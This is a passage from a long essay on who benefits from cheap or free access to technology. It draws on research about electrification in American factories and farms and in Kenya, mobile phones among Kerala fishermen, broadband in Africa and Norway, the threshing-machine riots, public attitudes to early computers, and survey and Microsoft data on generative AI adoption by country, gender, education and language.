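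For about three decades before 1919, output per unit of capital and labour in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Over the same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) judged the energy savings less important than the extra output that firms got from the same workers and equipment.

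Owners sensibly waited, because their old factories still worked and knocking one down to save on belts would have lost them money. They rebuilt when investment was booming and electricity had become cheaper. Economists use the term "complements" for the things that make a technology worth having, and the main complement to electricity was a new factory building.

Cheap electricity also mattered, and it came from centralisation. Prices fell substantially in real terms after about 1914, as large regional power companies built bigger stations and longer lines, and their capacity overtook that of factories' own generators. Manufacturers as a group increasingly bought power instead of generating it, and productivity surged. State governments regulated the power companies' rates, so a factory that couldn't easily change supplier had some protection from price rises, whereas a business that rents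 a closed AI model has no regulator of that kind.

It is harder to say how much workers gained. Real hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, but David and Wright link this most directly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which made labour scarce. They argue that electrified plants also made reliable, long-serving workers more valuable, because one careless person could disrupt the whole flow of production. Employers raised their hiring standards, which probably made it harder for workers who no longer met them to find jobs.

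### American farms and Kenyan homes

Fewer than one American farm in ten had electricity in 1930, and nearly all had it by 1960. Lewis and Severnini (2017), in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, measured what the farms gained. They compared rural counties as large power stations opened at varying distances from them, because a nearby station made connection cheaper. Companies chose the sites for cheap fuel, cooling water and city customers, so a county's distance from a station had little to do with how its farms were doing.

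Electricity raised the value of farmland and houses and increased farm employment, but did little for local incomes. Lewis and Severnini estimate that the typical farm would have given up 24% of its annual income to have electricity. About 60% of the benefit came from better living conditions rather than from farming. A washing machine saved about nine hours a week, and an electric pump saved the typical household from walking a mile a day to fetch water. Most of these gains would not show up in income data. But rising land values benefit landowners, so tenants who got electricity could also have faced higher rents.

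The effects also lasted long after other counties got electricity. By 2000, counties connected early had 15% more people and 18% more jobs than similar counties connected later. Some of the early counties had become suburbs, where farming had shrunk and the newcomers were increasingly white and educated, so many of the people who gained there can't have been the farmers of the 1930s.

The Kenyan experiment had a much stronger design and a much more disappointing result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020) studied 2,289 households without electricity in 150 rural communities. They worked with the government's Rural Electrification Authority to offer randomly chosen groups of households a cheaper connection to the grid. The normal price was $398, while most rural households had less than $1,000 a year per person. Because chance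 decided who got the offer, any later difference between the groups should be due to the offer.

Cutting the price of an electricity connection by 57%, to about $171, raised the share of households that connected by less than 25 percentage points, a smaller increase than officials had expected. Those that connected used very little power. Lee and colleagues surveyed the households about 16 and 32 months after connection and found no meaningful effect on their economic situation, health, children's test scores or knowledge of politics. They estimated that the benefit to households was worth roughly a fifth of what the connections cost to build. J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments, notes that families who paid for a connection may have spent less on food, health or schooling to do so.

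Thirty-two months is a short time by the standards of American factories, but more time alone doesn't seem to be enough. Masselus (2024) reports on 41 communities in rural Rwanda up to ten years after the grid reached them. Almost half of the households were still unconnected, and those with electricity used little and did not use more over time.

In a companion paper, *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?* (2019), Lee and colleagues ask why other research had found large gains. One study of South Africa found that electrification raised women's employment by about 9 percentage points, from a starting level of 7%. It relied on flat land being cheaper to wire, and it assumes that flat land doesn't help women find jobs in any other way. Later studies with fewer such assumptions mostly found small effects or none, so part of the disagreement is probably about method.

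What people could do with the power probably explains the rest. American income per person in 1935 was about eight times that of Kenya or India when their electrification programmes began. The American government also lent families money for appliances and taught farmers how to cool milk and irrigate with electric pumps. A Kenyan family that gets a connection but can't afford a refrigerator can use the power for little more than a light bulb and charging a phone. The grid was also often unreliable.

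Lee and colleagues also found signs that households willing to pay more for an electricity connection gained more from it than those who would take one only for free. The evidence is tentative, and some families may have wanted a connection badly but could not borrow to pay for one. If the pattern holds, each further price cut brings in households that benefit less than earlier ones, so the average gain shrinks as access widens, even while the total keeps rising.

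### Phones, cables and broadband

Cheap communication has a better record among poor people. The best-known evidence comes from sardine fishing in the Indian state of Kerala, where phone companies introduced mobile service in stages from 1997. For *The Digital Provide* (2007), Robert Jensen tracked about 300 fishing boats and 15 beach markets week by week and compared stretches of coast before and after they got mobile service. Without phones, fishermen usually landed their catch at their home beach and sometimes brought in more fish than buyers there wanted. They threw the surplus away while people a few miles along the coast went without fish.

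Fishermen with phones called several markets from the sea and sailed to the one with the best price. Prices along the coast became similar, and waste, which had been roughly 5 to 8% of the catch, almost disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8%, and the price consumers paid fell by about 4%. Boats without phones also gained, though less, because the markets they sold in worked better. Many of the people who gained, including those buying fish, therefore never used the technology.

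Price information doesn't always have this effect. In an experiment published in 2012, Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten gave farmers in the Indian state of Maharashtra a free year of crop prices and weather reports by text message. They found no significant effect on the prices the farmers received. Farmers who hear of a better price in another town still have to transport their crop there, whereas a fisherman already at sea can change course for the price of some fuel.

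In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen studied how faster internet affected jobs. Undersea cables reached the African coast on different dates around 2010, and existing land cables carried the faster connection inland. Hjort and Poulsen compared people living within about 500 metres of a land cable with people a little further away, before and after the undersea cable arrived. Using surveys from 12 countries, they found that the chance of having a job rose by up to 13%, depending on the survey. Most of the new jobs were skilled, but less educated people gained too, and the jobs didn't seem to have moved from neighbouring areas. New firms opened and existing ones became more productive.

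This result now looks shaky. David Roodman reanalysed the data in 2024 and attributed most of the effect on jobs to errors in the mapped locations and to the narrow strip of land that counted as connected. Many of the surveys recorded where people lived too roughly to tell 500 metres from two kilometres. The African finding shouldn't be given much weight until someone reproduces it with better location data.

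Cheap access to a technology can help people who are already ahead, as it did with broadband in Norway. The government wanted broadband everywhere at a uniform price, but limited funds meant some municipalities got it years before others. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (2015), by Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad, uses those differences in timing to estimate broadband's effects, with records of firms and their workers from the early 2000s. When coverage in a municipality rose by ten percentage points, the wages of college-educated workers rose by about 0.2%, while those of less educated workers fell slightly. In firms that adopted broadband, skilled workers became more productive and unskilled workers became less productive.

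Akerman and colleagues attribute this to the tasks people do. Broadband helped with analysis and problem-solving, which graduates did more of, and took over some routine work that less educated employees had done. This put the less educated employees at a disadvantage even though they had the same access as everyone else, at the same price.

### What the poorer users already had

The fishermen in Kerala had boats, nets and fuel, and buyers were waiting on other beaches. They lacked only the price, which they could get by phone. The Kenyan households lacked an electricity connection, but they also lacked most of the appliances that would use it. Cheap access helped a great deal when it was the only thing missing, but very little when people lacked many other things too. American farmers were in between, and government loans provided much of what they still needed.

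Competition also affected who gained. In Kerala, many boats sold to many buyers, so part of the saving reached consumers as a lower price. A single merchant who owned every boat could have cut the same waste and kept the money. In the American countryside, land near a power line was scarce, so part of the gain went to landowners. Once a cheap technology is everywhere, its benefit tends to go to whoever controls what is still scarce.

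The outcome in the Norwegian case depended on whether the technology worked alongside people or replaced them, and a lower price sped up both. Missing complements or a lack of competition can't explain it.

### How far the history applies to AI

Some of these obstacles are lower for AI. People can use a chatbot on a phone they probably already have, and give it instructions in ordinary language. Like the Kerala fishermen, a user with a question about a sick goat or a tax form mainly lacks information. A firm that wants AI to change how it works is more like the factory owner with a shaft and belts. It may have to reorganise jobs, tidy its records and decide who checks the output, although replacing software is faster than replacing a four-storey building. The forty-year wait for electricity shows that AI's effects could also be delayed, but it is a poor guide to how long the delay would last.

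AI also differs from broadband, which carried information to people who already knew how to use it. An AI model can supply some of the skill itself, for example by writing a letter or finding an error in a program. This might reverse the Norwegian result by helping less skilled workers most, or it might let employers do without them. The history of broadband can't show which will happen, and experiments with AI are a better guide.

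The long-run studies are biased towards technologies that succeeded, because Comin and Mestieri chose ones for which good records exist in both rich and poor countries. Their figures are also national averages, so a country could reach the Western level of use while the poorest half of its people did not use the technology at all. Hardly any of this research asked people whether they felt more in control of their lives.

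These studies are mostly about price and availability, with little on ownership. The Kenyan grid, the Norwegian broadband lines and the Kerala phone network were all services that somebody else ran and could cut off. None of the studies compares people who rented a technology with people who owned it at the same price. Before the grid reached them, American farmers could buy their own generator, which no power company could switch off. A small one cost at least $2,300 and usually more than $500 a year to run, and Lewis and Severnini report that fewer than 4% of farms had one in 1930.

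## When threshing machines and computers felt imposed

In 1830 English farm labourers smashed hundreds of their employers' threshing machines. In 1964 students in California made a university's punched cards a symbol of what they disliked about large institutions. Both groups were affected persons, because somebody else had chosen the machine. Many independent farmers owned threshing machines from the start, so that case shows how people felt about a decentralised machine they didn't own. Computers began in large organisations and families could buy them only later, so they show whether feelings changed once ownership spread.

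### Machines that farmers owned

A threshing machine separates grain from its husks. Labourers had done this by hand with flails, and the work had provided up to half of their winter income. With a horse-powered machine, each worker could thresh about five times as much. Farmers bought more of the machines after 1810, as prices fell and breakdowns became rarer. The farmers owned the machines outright, so they had what amounts to decentralised access.

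The Swing riots, named after an invented leader, "Captain Swing", began in Kent in August 1830. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including machine-breaking, arson and attacks on officials. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Historians had blamed the riots on the machines, but also on a bad harvest, the loss of common land and a failing system of poor relief. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to separate the effect of the machines from these other causes. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, usually because a farm was for sale or to let, and added machines recorded in official farming surveys. They compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one or more. After they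 allowed for population, occupations, region and distance from the first riot, each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 more incidents, compared with an average of 0.31 incidents per parish.

Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying a machine, which would hide part of the machines' effect on unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to estimate that effect. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the mood of their labourers. These parishes also had fewer riots from 1830 to 1832, although they had been about as peaceful as the others before 1830. Caprettini and Voth estimate from this comparison that one extra machine caused between 6.4 and 6.6 more incidents.

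That figure is too high to take literally, though the direction of the effect is more believable. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had an advertised machine, so each machine in the data probably represents several unrecorded ones. If the data included one machine in nine everywhere, the effect would be about 0.7 incidents per machine. The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through the machines, but wheat-growing may have changed village life in other ways.

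Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres, and found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the nearer half. They explain this in Hirschman's terms. Labourers near a factory town could leave for other work ("exit"), while the rest could only protest ("voice"), which in 1830 meant arson and machine-breaking. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had once kept a cow or a few sheep. They call both results suggestive, because the soil method was too weak to use on half the parishes at a time.

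Riots are also an imperfect measure of feeling, because a man who left for a mill town may have resented the machine as much as a neighbour who stayed and broke it.

Cheaper threshing machines did not help the labourers and probably made things worse for them, since more farmers could afford one. Even a labourer who bought a machine would have had no wheat of his own to thresh. Labourers needed land or other work for the winter.

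### Why the labourers got so little

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that workers don't automatically share in the gains from better machines. Suppose ten men with flails need all winter to thresh a farm's wheat. With a machine that makes each man five times as productive, two can do the work in the same time. A third would have nothing to do, so the farmer has no reason to hire him or to raise anyone's pay.

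Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers gain when a technology creates new tasks for them and when they have enough power to claim a share. That power can come from a union, a vote or other employers who want them. In 1830, English farm labourers had little of any of these. In the parishes with threshing machines, 7.6% were out of work in winter, against 5.5% elsewhere, and the machines made no difference in summer. Acemoglu and Johnson date broad gains for British workers to later in the century, when railways and new industries needed more people, and workers won stronger unions and wider voting rights.

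Their evidence is historical, and in most of their cases several things changed at once. A shortage of workers can also raise wages where workers are poorly organised, as it did in American industry in the 1920s, when mass immigration had ended and unions were losing members.

Voth's remedy is compensation. He told the American Economic Association that welfare systems let a society adopt productive machines while making sure that "people don't lose out too much". Money would have fed the threshers through the winter and might well have prevented the fires, but it would not have given them a say in the farmer's decision. People feel a technology is imposed on them when they lack that say.

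### Fear in the office and anger at the university

The first office computers put few people out of work, but office workers feared them anyway. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes research by the historian Charles Yood, who traces part of the fear to how companies prepared to buy a computer. They sent in engineers to look for work to automate, and employees had to explain the dullest parts of their jobs to efficiency experts. Employees didn't believe managers' promises that nobody would be fired. A 1961 government study found that 20 companies had laid off nine of the 2,800 people whose work was affected by a large computer. Yood warns that this number makes the employers look better than they were, because some moved staff elsewhere or waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant.

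Most people outside these offices encountered the computer through punched cards, stiff cards whose holes recorded information for a machine to read. *Do not fold, spindle or mutilate* (Lubar, 1991) follows the card from government cheques in the 1930s to telephone and electricity bills in the 1950s. Its title is a warning that appeared on the cards (a spindle was a spike on which clerks filed their papers). A crease could jam the machine, so customers had to treat the card as the company's machine required.

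The University of California at Berkeley used punched cards to register students for classes. The Free Speech Movement began there in late 1964, after the university stopped students from raising money for political causes on campus, and the protesters adopted the card as their emblem. One wore a sign asking people not to fold, spindle or mutilate him. Others punched holes spelling "STRIKE" into blank cards and wore them as badges. Somebody fed obscenities into a university computer, which printed them in the class lists. Students also burned their registration cards, as others burned draft cards.

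Lubar thinks the technical tricks were rarely more than pranks, but they show that some of the protesters could work the machines well and were still angry. The protesters wanted to campaign on campus and to have the university stop treating them as numbers, and having their own computers would not have given them either.

### The promise of a personal computer

Ted Nelson, a writer and computer visionary, thought ordinary people should take over the machines. In *Computer Lib*, Nelson (1974) insisted that anyone could understand computers and blamed experts for making them a mystery. He called these experts a priesthood, and large organisations could not run without them. His slogan was "Computer power to the people!", and he declared the book to be for personal freedom and against coercion.

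A reviewer for Science for the People's *Book Review* liked Nelson's attack on "cybercrud", his word for using computers to put things over on people, but doubted that most people needed programming lessons. Knowing a programming language is little help to someone whose electricity company won't correct a wrong bill.

Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) explains how the computer's image changed. It distinguishes the political protesters of the 1960s from others in the counterculture who distrusted politics and hoped to change society through small communities, new ways of thinking and good tools. The writer Stewart Brand and his *Whole Earth Catalog* brought this second group together with Californian engineers, and by the 1990s their circle was presenting the computer as a means of personal liberation. Unlike the Berkeley students, who had demanded rights from an institution,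 this circle offered people tools. But Turner describes an influential network of writers, engineers and entrepreneurs, whose enthusiasm is poor evidence of what everyone else felt.

### What the polls asked

Opinion polls cover the public better, but few repeated a question. Robert Lee's *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution* (1970) found two independent attitudes among Americans, so the same person could see computers both as useful tools and as awesome machines that could think. Morrison's *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (1983) found Australians worried about losing jobs, dehumanisation and computers' control over their lives. Morrison wondered whether attitudes had worsened since Lee's study, but comparing North Americans with Australians can't show whether they had.

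In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), a group of computing associations, ran a national survey with *Time* magazine. About four years later the magazine *Creative Computing* put similar statements to 300 adults and 543 young people. Its *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) compares the adults' answers with the earlier ones. The pollster Louis Harris asked a question about privacy in the same words several times from 1974 to 1983. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) collected his results in *Electronic Record Systems and the Privacy Act* (1986).

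| What people agreed with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number | 54% (1971) | 37% (about 1975) |
| A person cannot escape the influence of computers | about 92% (1971) | 92% (about 1975) |
| The present use of computers is an actual threat to personal privacy | 38% (1974) | 51% (1983) |

The drop from 54% to 37% came too early to be credited to the personal computer, since the Apple II did not go on sale until 1977. The readers of a computing magazine may also have liked computers more than a national sample did. The statement closest to felt imposition, that nobody can escape the influence of computers, had as much support as before. It is an imperfect measure, though, because people can find something inescapable without minding it.

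The Harris results are more useful because the wording stayed the same and the years include the arrival of home computers. The share who saw a threat to privacy rose from 41% in 1977 to 54% in December 1978, then fell to 51% in 1983, a drop small enough to be chance. But the share who saw no threat rose from 33% to 42% between 1978 and 1983, so the public may have become a little calmer as home computers spread.

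Harris also asked how concerned people were about threats to their privacy in general, and the share who were "very concerned" rose from 31% in December 1978 to 48% in 1983. A writer could therefore report growing alarm or slight relief, depending on which question they cited.

According to The Michigan Daily's *Big Brother is here, poll says* (1983), only 10% of the 1,256 adults in Harris's survey owned a computer, and 45% said they knew how to use one. More than half of the adults thought computers threatened privacy, and Harris said this included the people most familiar with new technology. Familiarity is different from ownership, but if personal experience removed the fear, these people should have been less worried than the rest.

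Many of the same people liked computers. In the 1983 survey, 83% thought science and technology had done more good than harm, and 68% wanted sharp limits on the use of computers to preserve privacy. Lee's two independent attitudes help explain how a parent could enjoy a home computer and still worry about the one at the credit bureau.

### The same computer under two kinds of control

The metallurgist Ursula Franklin offers a way to explain this difference in *The Real World of Technology* (1990). She calls a technology holistic when the worker controls the whole process, like a potter who decides how thick a pot should be while making it. A technology is prescriptive when someone divides the job into steps, gives each worker one step, and specifies in advance how to do it.

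Franklin's main example of a prescriptive technology is bronze casting in China more than 3,000 years ago. One group made a model of the vessel, another made and fired a clay mould in pieces, and a third poured in up to a thousand kilograms of molten metal. The mould-maker had little freedom, since a piece that didn't fit would ruin everyone else's work. Control passed to whoever organised the steps. She accepts that such methods have raised living standards, but she calls them "designs for compliance", because people who work this way come to see outside control as normal and necessary. If she is right, a lack of resentment may only mean that people have got used to having no say.

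Franklin also distinguishes technology that makes work easier from technology that increases control over it. In her example, a word processor on its own helps a typist, but once an employer links it to others in a system, a manager can time the typists and break up their assignments. Her distinction between holistic and prescriptive work also applies to word processing. A novelist who drafts and rearranges chapters on a computer works holistically, while an insurance clerk who fills in standard paragraphs from a queue does prescriptive work, perhaps on the same model of computer.

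A clerk who bought the computer could take it home but would still have to work through the queue. A university researcher may use the university's machine but decide everything about the work.

The small computers that Nelson's readers wanted also reached government offices. The agencies that OTA surveyed had a few thousand in 1980 and about 100,000 in 1985. OTA observed that these machines gave individual officials power over information that they had not had with large central computers. The machines also made it easier for an official to start a private file on members of the public. People had a legal right to see and correct such records but would struggle to learn that they existed. Only 10 of 119 agencies had updated their privacy rules for small computers. Congress had rejected a national data centre in the 1960s partly because it thought scattered records would be easier to oversee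 than a central store, but small computers made scattered records harder to oversee.

Someone who bought a home computer in 1983 may well have felt more in control of computers than before, though Harris's published results do not separate owners from everyone else. But owning a computer did not let them correct a mistake in their file at the welfare office. They still had to find out that the file existed and persuade an official to change it.

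## Who uses AI when it is free or cheap

Many people can already use capable AI through the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Yet use still differs greatly between rich and poor, graduates and non-graduates, and men and women. People who don't use AI mostly give reasons other than price.

Researchers call such differences a digital divide and distinguish three levels: whether people have and use a technology, how well and for what purpose they use it, and how much they benefit. Someone in a village without electricity can't open a chatbot. Someone else may open one every day but believe it when it cites laws that don't exist. A clerk may use one expertly while the employer keeps all the savings.

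### Nearly one working-age person in five

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, in a given period. It starts from anonymised data on its own products, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices, according to its report *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The share reached 18.8%, or roughly a billion people, in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The figures for late 2025 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). The "Global North" and "Global South" are, broadly, the richer and poorer countries.

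| Period | World | Global North | Global South | South's share as a percentage of North's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 56% |

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes AI use as growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South, which is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3). Because the South started lower, proportional growth was much closer, at 11% in the North and 9% in the South. In the next quarter, proportional growth was slightly faster in the South. Poorer countries are therefore not catching up, but they are not falling much further behind in proportional terms.

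Living near the companies that make AI doesn't seem to have much effect on whether people use it. More than 70% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 31.3% in the United States.

The share of Americans who use AI is uncertain, though. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed people directly and found that 45% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 and 56% in November 2025. Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025 was 28.3%, about half that. Survey respondents may be counting a single try on a phone, which Microsoft's data would miss, or Microsoft's adjustments may be wrong. Both methods show use rising. Neither figure measures how much people use AI, so someone who asked it one question counts the same as someone who works with it all day.

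### Why people with free access stay away

A Danish survey from ChatGPT's early days is still useful because it asked people why they weren't using ChatGPT when they expected it to save them time. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* reports the survey, which covered 18,000 people between November 2023 and January 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard chose 11 occupations in which ChatGPT could do part of the work, including teaching, journalism and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and employment.

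Almost all of these workers had heard of ChatGPT, and 41% had used it for work, but only 7% had a current paid subscription. Women were 16 percentage points less likely to have used it for work than men in the same occupation. Among colleagues at the same workplace with a similar mix of tasks, the gap was still 12 points. Users tended to be younger and less experienced, yet they had earned slightly more than non-users in the same occupation before ChatGPT came out.

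The workers thought ChatGPT could halve the time they spent on about a third of their tasks, but only about 23% of those who thought this about a task planned to use ChatGPT for it in the next two weeks. Of those who did not plan to, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9% said they feared losing their job to ChatGPT or becoming dependent on it.

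Humlum and Vestergaard also ran an experiment in which they told a randomly chosen group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save on the tasks in their own jobs. This had a lasting effect on the workers' beliefs, but two weeks later they had used ChatGPT no more than the others. The result fits the reasons the workers gave, since two weeks is too short to arrange a course or change a company rule. It also suggests that advertising the benefits would not have increased use much by itself.

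Women were about as optimistic as men about the time savings, but they more often said they needed training, while men more often faced restrictions from employers. Some of this reported need for training may have been reluctance to experiment, because workers who had already tried ChatGPT mentioned training less often. Price may also have mattered to some workers. OpenAI reserved its best model for paying customers at the time, so anyone disappointed by the free model had to pay to find out whether the other was better.

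*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,906 adults in Italy, including people outside the workplace, between May and August 2025. It recruited volunteers through social media, messaging apps and newspapers, and 69% of respondents were graduates, compared with about 15% of the population. The 80% of respondents who had used a chatbot in the past year are therefore a poor guide to Italy as a whole, for which Microsoft's estimate was about 28%. Comparisons between groups within the sample are more informative.

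Among people of similar age, education, income and region, women's odds of using a chatbot were 60% lower than men's. Odds are the share who use a chatbot divided by the share who don't, so if 80% of the men in a group used one, about 62% of the women would. The odds were about 1.7 times as high for graduates as for non-graduates, and the ratio was about the same between people who considered themselves well off and those who placed themselves near the bottom. Older people used chatbots much less, and the gap between men and women widened from 5 percentage points among those under 35 to 17 among those aged 65 or over.

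Each additional kind of language software people had used, such as machine translation or a voice assistant, raised their odds of using a chatbot by 86%. People who did not use earlier tools are therefore less likely to use chatbots, even when they are free.

The survey included 373 non-users. About 40% of them either didn't know about chatbots or didn't know how to use them, and most of this group said help with understanding and using them might change their minds. The other 60% preferred not to use chatbots or saw no use for them, and nearly a third of them said nothing would interest them in future use. Both groups wanted assurances about privacy and reliability. The published breakdown has no category for people who found chatbots too expensive, so cost cannot be ruled out as a reason, but a further price cut would do little to persuade people who see no use for a free service.

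This lack of interest may be reasonable. Savoldi and colleagues cite American research in which non-users wanted help with planning care, housework and physical problems around the home, while chatbots mostly help with writing and programming. Developers improve their models partly by studying the people who already use them, so the models may keep improving at office work but remain of little use to someone looking after an elderly parent.

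### Power cuts and poorly supported languages

In poorer countries, people often lack more basic things. Microsoft's researchers blame the gap in AI use between North and South on unequal access to the internet, electricity and basic digital skills, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds poor management and weak institutions. Kenyan households that got a cheap electricity connection similarly lacked the other things they needed to make use of it. Even a free chatbot costs money to use if the user has to buy mobile data by the megabyte.

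Lowering the price of AI cannot remove the language barrier. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, summarise earlier work by Microsoft researchers on languages that are rare in the text used to train AI models. Countries where people speak well-represented languages had adopted AI at about twice the rate of the others. Most of that difference is associated with income, internet access and demographics, but after the researchers adjusted for these, use in countries with poorly represented languages was still 20% lower than predicted.

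Daepp and Slaughter also looked at language choice among 54,841 regular users of the free version of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 227 countries and territories, from April to September 2024. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally larger than the share of the population estimated to know English. African languages were almost absent.

They then compared this with 15 AI models' scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning in different languages. The scores averaged about 65 for languages of Europe and the Americas, 58 for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41 for African ones. People seldom used a language other than English unless models scored at least about 65 in it. This doesn't prove that poor quality drove people to English, because early users in Lagos or Dhaka were probably more educated than their neighbours and more used to writing in English. Models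 have also improved in many languages since 2024.

South Korea's experience suggests that more people may use a free AI service when it gets better in their language. Microsoft reports that GPT-3.5, once the best model available to free users of ChatGPT, scored 16 on the Korean university entrance exam. GPT-4o scored 75, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 100. The share of working-age Koreans using generative AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 30.7% in the second, and reached 40.6% by the second quarter of 2026. The basic service was free throughout, so price is unlikely to explain the rise. But the government was also promoting AI in schools and public services, and a craze for turning photographs into cartoons in the style of a Japanese film studio brought in many new users. All three happened at about the same time, and Microsoft cannot tell how much each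 contributed.

### Whether free and open services brought in more people

DeepSeek is the best-known case of an open model reaching people whom American companies had not reached. The company published the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone copy and change them, and offered a free chatbot. According to Microsoft, DeepSeek became most popular in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and its use in Africa was an estimated two to four times as high as in other regions. Few people took it up in Israel or South Korea, where other services already suited them.

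These places differ in too many ways to show what effect openness had. American AI services face restrictions in several of the countries where DeepSeek did best, so people there often had few alternatives. A closed Chinese chatbot might have done as well. In Africa, users didn't need the credit card that Western companies required for their better versions, and Huawei and other partners promoted DeepSeek and built it into telephone companies' services. Anyone who uses DeepSeek's own app still has centralised access. The open weights mainly help firms and programmers who want to run the model or build on it.

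It is also unclear whether DeepSeek led more people to use AI or took users from other services. Microsoft's estimates of the share of people using any generative AI show no surge in the countries where DeepSeek was strongest.

| Country | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 1.2 |
| China | 15.4% | 16.3% | 0.9 |
| Iran | 9.6% | 10.7% | 1.1 |
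| Belarus | 7.6% | 8.4% | 0.8 |
| Russia | 7.6% | 8.0% | 0.4 |
| Cuba | 5.7% | 6.1% | 0.4 |
| India | 14.2% | 15.7% | 1.4 |
| Brazil | 15.6% | 17.1% | 1.5 |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 4.8 |

The five countries where DeepSeek was most popular each gained fewer percentage points than the world as a whole, although Iran and Belarus grew a little faster in relative terms. DeepSeek's breakthrough came in January 2025, so the first column already includes some of its effect, and a fair test would need figures from 2024. Microsoft's data may also be less reliable in countries where it does little business.

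The African estimates are even less reliable. Microsoft gives Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and nine other West African countries the same estimates, 8.7% and then 9.3%, probably because it applied one regional figure to all of them. This makes it impossible to see whether a DeepSeek promotion in one country had any effect.

India looks like a better test of price, because several AI companies gave Indians free subscriptions to their paid versions in the second half of 2025. The share of working-age Indians using AI rose by 1.4 percentage points. Brazil started from a similar level and gained about as much, so there is no sign that the offers raised the share. But some of the offers began only late in the year, and the two countries differ in many other ways. The offers were also more likely to change how existing users used AI than to attract new ones, since anyone could already use the basic versions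 for free. A better test would measure how often people used AI before the offer, during it, and once they had to pay.

The United Arab Emirates has the highest AI use in the world. Microsoft credits the country's government, which appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and put AI into public services years before ChatGPT. Microsoft cites a poll in which about 67% of people there trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. The country is also rich and almost everyone there is online, so government policy can't be the only reason for its high use. Government promotion may also have raised use in ways unrelated to price, such as by making AI familiar.

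### What people do once they have it

Even as more people use chatbots, they use them in different ways. Research on the early internet found that better-off people spent a larger share of their time online on news, email and other practical things, while poorer people spent more of theirs on entertainment. Across countries, early use of Copilot followed the opposite pattern. Daepp and Slaughter had an AI model sort 686,722 conversations by purpose, and checked a sample of its decisions against those of two people. Schoolwork was the main purpose for most users in two-thirds of the countries. A larger share of users concentrated on schoolwork in poorer countries, and on leisure in richer ones.

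This could be good news if a teenager in a school with few teachers can now get a patient explanation of algebra. But the teenager could also be copying the answers, and the categories don't separate the two uses. Daepp and Slaughter also suggest that students may be the first people in poor countries to try AI, and that professionals in rich countries may have moved their work to paid services and now use free Copilot only for casual questions. The researchers took at most 250 users from each country and excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations, so they compared active users, not whole populations.

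Within Italy, differences in use were more closely linked to training and education. Savoldi and colleagues found that people with some training in AI used chatbots more often for learning, writing and generating ideas. Training made no clear difference to how often people looked up facts or chatted for fun. Trained users typically did six of 24 listed activities, compared with four for untrained users. "Training" included watching tutorials at home, so some of these people had probably trained because they already liked using AI. A course might therefore do less for someone whose employer made them attend.

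Women in the survey used chatbots for fewer activities than men, typically four compared with six, but devoted more of them to work or study. The researchers suggest that women may be more cautious with the technology and so use it mainly when they have a clear purpose.

Savoldi and colleagues worry most about older users. People aged 65 or over were the most inclined to look up facts with a chatbot but the least confident that they could recognise its mistakes. About 40% of all users said they had found errors or bias in a chatbot's answers, and another 24% weren't sure. Some had received references to laws that did not exist. Free access to a chatbot could leave an older user worse informed than a phone call to a tax office would.

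### Scientists who could choose open models

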